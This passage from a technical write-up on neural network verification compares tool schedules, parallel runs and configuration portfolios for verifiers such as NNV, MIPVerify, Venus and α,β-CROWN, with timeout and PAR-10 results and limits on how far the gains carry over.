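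A schedule also keeps the first tool's mistakes, because the second tool runs only on instances for which the first gave no answer. On SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers, NeuralSAT solved all 100 instances and SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. Running SuperSimple first and accepting its answers would lower the score from NeuralSAT's 1,000 points to −1,240.

### Running tools in parallel

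With two machines, both tools can start at once, and the run ends when either one returns an answer. SuperSimple and NNV would then solve at least 115 ACAS Xu instances in 20 seconds, against 101 for the schedule, because NNV starts immediately. But this uses up to twice as much machine time. If the total has to stay at 116 machine-seconds per instance, each tool gets 58 seconds. NNV solves 175 instances in that time, slightly fewer than the 177 it solves with the full time, and SuperSimple's machine sits idle after about the first ten seconds. Running the tools in parallel therefore makes most sense when a quick answer matters more than total machine time, or when one tool mainly needs the processor and the other mainly needs the GPU.

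A portfolio can also consist of one tool with different settings. König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn built such portfolios for MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that translate the problem into a mixed-integer program and pass it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Sixty-two of Gurobi's settings seemed relevant to its speed, but no single configuration significantly improved the average time. One configuration was 500 times as fast as the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default solved.

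König therefore used Hydra, a method that adds one configuration at a time and rewards it only for improving on the configurations already chosen. The search took 192 hours, plus time for validation. The finished portfolio ran two or four configurations in parallel, with the same total processor time as the default:

| Verifier | Network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | PAR-10, default | PAR-10, portfolio |
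|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Robust MNIST classifier | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 s | 8,478 s |
| MIPVerify | Standard MNIST classifier | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 s | 1,844 s |
| Venus | Robust MNIST classifier | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 s | 636 s |
| Venus | Standard MNIST classifier | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 s | 272 s |
| Venus | ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 s | 443 s |

The PAR-10 scores are in processor seconds and cover only instances that at least one of the compared approaches solved. König's summary gives a speedup of 4.7 for MIPVerify on the robust classifier, relative to the default on 32 cores. The speedup is 2.4 relative to the default on one core, which is the strongest baseline. This is still a substantial improvement for a change that doesn't alter the verification method. On ACAS Xu, the portfolio solved only one more instance, so the benefit was nearly all in speed.

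Portfolios are already common in ordinary software verification. *CHCVerif* (2025) reports that about a third of the entries in SV-COMP 2025 used a portfolio or algorithm selection, in which a program chooses one tool or configuration for each problem. Selection avoids running several tools, but a wrong choice can leave the problem unsolved. For neural networks, Kaulen and Hoos turned to configuring α,β-CROWN automatically in a 2026 paper. Ladner and colleagues cite that paper when discussing how complex such tools are to configure.

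Sometimes the fastest approach is to use the complete verifier only at the end. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searched for good settings for training easily verified networks and scored the candidates with faster, incomplete verification. Kaulen's six networks averaged 139 hours of timeouts each. An earlier benchmark of training methods needed up to 250 evaluations, which would add up to almost 35,000 hours of timeouts at that rate. The risk is that incomplete verification ranks two candidates differently from the complete verifier.

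### Why the gains may not carry over

Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each tool and benchmark, so their results do not show that a predictor trained on one network works on another. A predictor could also be less accurate on a new machine, because one of its inputs is the time per GPU batch. Ten seconds into a run, predicting the total running time was harder than predicting a timeout, and the running-time predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful. Reliable predictions would have made it much easier to plan schedules for new instances.

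König's configuration search needs instances that at least some settings can solve. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu instances even with 38,400 processor seconds each, so König left that combination out.

All these methods depend on the time limit they were tuned for. Running SuperSimple for ten seconds before NNV helps under a 17.5-second limit but hurts under a 28-second one. Some tools also tie their internal schedule to the limit. On two of the MNIST benchmarks, α,β-CROWN spent up to the first 40% of its time on a mixed-integer method, which meant up to 240 seconds under the 600-second limit. Under a 60-second limit, the same rule would give that method at most 24 seconds, so a predictor trained on the longer runs would be applied to a different search.

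If a tool's behaviour does not depend on the time limit, runs recorded with a 600-second limit are enough to retrain the predictor for any shorter limit. Training one forest takes less than a quarter of a second. A longer limit requires new runs, including on the instances that timed out.
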